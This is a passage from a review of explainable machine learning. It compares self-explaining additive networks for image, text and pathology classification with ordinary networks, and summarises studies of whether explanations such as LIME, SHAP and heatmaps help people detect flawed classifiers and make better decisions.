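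**Sums over groups.** Sum-of-Parts therefore assigns each term in the sum to a group of features. An attention module picks up to 20 groups, each with 20% of the image patches or words. An existing network, left unchanged, makes a prediction from each group alone, and a second module gives most groups a weight of zero. The output is the weighted sum of the group predictions. The choice of patches could in principle reveal the class by itself, in which case the group predictions would contribute little. To test this, the researchers trained another network to predict a photograph's class from the shapes of the groups alone, and it did no better than chance.

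**Sums over concepts.** *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoMIL, which uses a sparse autoencoder to describe each tissue patch by concepts. The score for a class is an exact sum over patches and concepts. Each term is the product of a fixed class coefficient, the patch's attention weight and the strength of the concept. A pathologist judged that 75% of the concepts found in one dataset and 86% in the other each captured a single feature of the tissue.

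The table compares accuracy with that of an ordinary network. For the slides, the ordinary network is standard attention pooling as Sun and colleagues trained it, and for Sum-of-Parts it is the unchanged network that the method builds on.

| Design | Task | Ordinary network | Self-explaining network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive MIL | Breast cancer in lymph nodes | 92.2% | 87.5% |
| Additive MIL | Prostate cancer | 89.2% | 90.5% |
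| ProtoMIL | Breast cancer in lymph nodes | 92.2% | 90.7% |
| ProtoMIL | Prostate cancer | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| Sum-of-Parts | Photographs | 90.3% | 73.3% |
| Sum-of-Parts | Questions about a text | 68.2% | 63.4% |

Javed and colleagues reported similar performance to ordinary networks, and the slide results are roughly consistent with that. But a transformer did better than all of these designs, with 93.8% on the lymph nodes and 93.9% on prostate cancer. Performance drops substantially on photographs, perhaps partly because the underlying network sees only a fifth of the image at a time.

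*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) introduces PiNets, which go back to using one coefficient per feature. A network computes the coefficients from the whole input, and the last step multiplies them by features the user has chosen, such as the raw pixels. Lobet and Chiaromonte avoid learned concepts because people may disagree about what these mean. They report that in image classification, PiNets' explanations are about as good as Grad-CAM's, with no loss of accuracy.

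### Should high-stakes decisions use only interpretable models?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can understand directly, partly because post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, users can't tell whether it is wrong for the case they are looking at.

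An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

The argument works well against surrogates for a whole model, but it is too strong for explanations of something narrower. For example, the removal effects of A, B and C are exactly right for that bag, even though they could not replace the classifier.

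Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The best evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features. A model with three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy further.

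Rudin argues that designers can build some interpretability into image and text models without losing accuracy. The table above only partly supports this for tissue slides, and Sum-of-Parts is a clear counterexample for photographs, at least with this design.

It is also doubtful whether these networks are interpretable in the sense that three rules are. Rudin objects that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them, and gives an example in which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost identical. Additive contributions avoid the problem of near-identical heatmaps because they differ between classes. But they don't show what the network detected in a patch, and *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* criticises additive heatmaps for giving users little insight.

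Rudin's strictest proposal is to ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require developers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule suits tissue slides better, because it would let a hospital see how much less accurate a model with an exact decomposition is, without deciding whether the network counts as interpretable.

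### What an exact sum leaves open

A self-explaining network still computes its coefficients θ(x) with layers that people cannot interpret. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network for small colour photographs uses eight layers to compute the coefficients and three to compute the concepts, so most of the computation may go into the coefficients.

Lobet and Chiaromonte describe a photograph of a cat beside a litter box. A network could recognise the litter box and use it to choose coefficients, but place them all on the cat. The sum would be exact and contain only the cat's pixels. To test for this, they propose multiplying the image by the coefficients, which erases the litter box, and running the network again. If the coefficients change, the network probably used something that the explanation left out.

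The reply to this objection is that an additive network's contributions sum exactly to its output, so the explanation always matches the arithmetic that produced the output. Explaining such a network requires no choice of kernel, random sample or replacement value, whereas LIME's coefficient for A changed sign with the kernel. If a patch of marker ink contributes 2.1 to a malignancy score of 2.5, that patch supplied most of the score.

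Developers can act on this kind of information. Sun and colleagues found that three of ProtoMIL's ten most influential concepts for prostate cancer had no diagnostic meaning and reflected blurred areas and tissue borders. They set these and other artefact concepts to zero and retrained the classifier. Accuracy stayed at 91.6% on prostate cancer and rose from 90.7% to 92.6% on the lymph nodes.

A contribution near zero is weaker evidence, because the ink, like item A, could add nothing itself and still change the weights of every other patch. To rule that out, the developer has to remove the ink and run the classifier again.

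## Do these explanations help people judge a classifier?

An explanation that correctly highlights marker ink on a tissue slide helps the hospital only if someone notices the ink, understands what the highlighting means and acts on it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *causal validity* from *causability*. An explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and causability if it gives a pathologist a clinically useful understanding. Users may misread a faithful explanation or be convinced by an unfaithful one. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice makes people trust the advice more.

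In experiments, LIME has helped people reject classifiers with obvious flaws and predict what a classifier of tabular data would output. In the largest test of LIME in decision-making, people's decisions were no more accurate with LIME than with the classifier's confidence.

### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people. The first two used the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, in which headers gave away the class. One classifier was trained on the original messages and another on a version with many of the misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on test messages from the same newsgroups (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

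Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six messages and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. There were four groups of 100 people, which differed in whether the explanations came from LIME or the greedy method and whether the messages were chosen by SP-LIME's selection procedure or at random. All four groups were good at identifying the better classifier. People did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and better with selected messages than with random ones. But no group chose without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

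In the second experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people each read explanations of ten messages, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each person. Five new people then worked on each of those ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages and knew nothing about machine learning. They only had to recognise that header words such as "Posting" were irrelevant.

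The third experiment is the best known. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled any animal on snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, one was a husky on snow and one was a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

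| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group, so some of this change may have come from looking at the same photographs a second time. It also had no sound classifier for comparison, so the students might have lost trust in a good one too. The flaw was easy to see because it filled the background of the pictures, and nearly half the students had suspected it before they saw any explanation.

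### Flaws that nobody has pointed out

Adebayo and colleagues found in automated tests that explanations rarely reveal a cue nobody is looking for. They then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted cue. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a classifier for use. A randomly chosen group learned beforehand that such cues might be present.

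The study did not include LIME. It compared SmoothGrad, a heatmap of gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, with a list of the most influential training examples and with TCAV, which measures how strongly the output responds to a concept that the user names, such as stripes. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | No warning: normal classifier | No warning: reliant classifier | Warning: normal classifier | Warning: reliant classifier |
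|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people less enthusiastic about the reliant classifier, but no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it, probably because TCAV can test a named suspicion directly, while someone looking at a heatmap has to judge whether a highlighted patch is a problem. The warning alone didn't help, since people who received it but saw no explanations rated the reliant classifier higher than the normal one.

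Professionals can miss flaws too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and so provides its own exact explanation. The task contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age.

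Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. On average, they found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38, couldn't explain it, and still concluded that it "makes sense".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. All of them had access to a tutorial, but only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation meant, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. People read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's, but some misread the GAM's charts too. Unfaithful explanations can't have caused those errors, because the GAM's explanations are exact.

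About half of the participants saw explanations scrambled so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered their confidence that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. People with more machine learning experience rated the model less ready for deployment.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this ability in 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students made 2,166 predictions about two classifiers. A BiLSTM based on an attention network classified sentences from film reviews, and a small network predicted income from census records.

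In one test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, predicted its output for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and made their predictions again. In the other, they saw an input and the classifier's output for it, and predicted what the classifier would do with an altered version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. The classifier was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't succeed by always giving the correct label.

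Before seeing explanations, the students were right 62.7% of the time on text and 70.7% on tables. LIME raised their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on tables (p = 0.014) but by only 1.0 point on text (p = 0.83). None of the other four methods, including Anchors, clearly improved accuracy on either kind of data when the two tests were combined.

The evidence for a difference between tables and text is weak. The gap between LIME's two gains is about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 13. Hase and Bansal also measured ten such gains, and by chance alone, at least one in ten would look as strong as LIME's result on tables about 13% of the time. A real difference is still plausible, because every census record has the same columns, so what a student learns about education from one explanation applies to the next person. Two film reviews may share hardly any important words.

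LIME sometimes failed on text because the explanation itself was misleading. In one sentence about a "bittersweet" film, replacing three words changed the output from positive to negative. LIME had listed five words, including those three, and given each a coefficient below 0.04, while its surrogate model had a constant of 0.91. A student who read this correctly would have expected the output to stay positive. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right after the students saw explanations.

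The students rated LIME highest on both kinds of data, at 4.8 out of 7 for text and 5.4 for tables. There was no detectable relationship between their ratings and whether they then predicted the output correctly. Surveys of what users like are therefore poor evidence that an explanation works. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP. Many said that its explanations matched their clinical experience, but one of the professionals admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is.

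### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

Many studies have found that people make better decisions when a classifier explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in these studies the classifier alone did better than people with its help. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the classifier was right 87.0% of the time. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the classifier more often will look helpful.

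Bansal and colleagues, who include LIME's co-creator Marco Tulio Ribeiro, therefore chose tasks in which people and the classifier were about equally accurate. About 100 people in each group judged whether 50 reviews were positive or negative, with advice from the transformer RoBERTa. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and RoBERTa 84%. People who saw its prediction and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that LIME considered most influential reached 88%. There was no significant gain from explanations on book reviews or on questions from a law school admission test either. (Explanations for the law questions came from people, not LIME.)

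In one version of the review task, Bansal and colleagues replaced LIME's highlights with phrases that one of them had picked by hand. This brought no significant improvement, so better highlights alone would probably not have solved the problem.

On beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the classifier's advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the averages don't show. But on book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the advice was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the classifier's mistakes on these reviews themselves. Participants learned the correct answer after every review, so they may have noticed the mistakes and started to rely on the classifier less. The classifier was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews in each set, so a few unusual reviews could have affected these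 results.

### Trials with clinicians

Good trials with clinicians are rare. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

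Another of the eight studies compared LIME, LRP and counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. The 118 participants, who were not medical experts, understood the counterfactual images better and trusted them more. A counterfactual image may be easier to understand because it shows what a change would look like, while LIME only marks where the evidence is.

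Other research has examined what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with advice from a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows how they reacted when the advice contradicted their own answer:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
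|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong answer | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted wrong advice after a correct answer | 92% | 35% |

A citation is a different kind of explanation from a LIME coefficient, and the questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways. But as with the beer reviews, supporting evidence made people accept advice more often, whether or not the advice was right.

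Clinicians may also fail to notice systematic bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias, but they didn't necessarily cause the drop in accuracy, since biased advice can mislead people without any explanation.

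The effect of explanations seems to depend on the user's experience. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diseases in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. These findings are compatible, because people who know little about a task can gain the most from good advice but are also the least able to spot bad advice.

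### Can the user check the explanation?

The workers who improved the newsgroup classifier could check each highlighted word against what they already knew. A radiologist who sees a heatmap over a suspicious shadow can confirm that the network used the right part of the scan, but not that it judged the shadow correctly, because the heatmap may look just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong.

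People may not check even when they can. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study could have looked up the records of the 38-year-olds, but most took the chart at face value. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also cites research from 2021 in which users often followed wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to stop and review the case.

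Sometimes an expert can see that an explanation looks wrong but can't tell what is at fault. In *Multiple Instance Learning for the Detection of Lymph Node and Omental Metastases* (2025), two pathologists examined attention heatmaps from an attention-pooling network built to detect the spread of ovarian cancer. Attention was generally higher on background tissue than on the cancer, but the heatmaps alone can't show whether the network relied on the wrong tissue.
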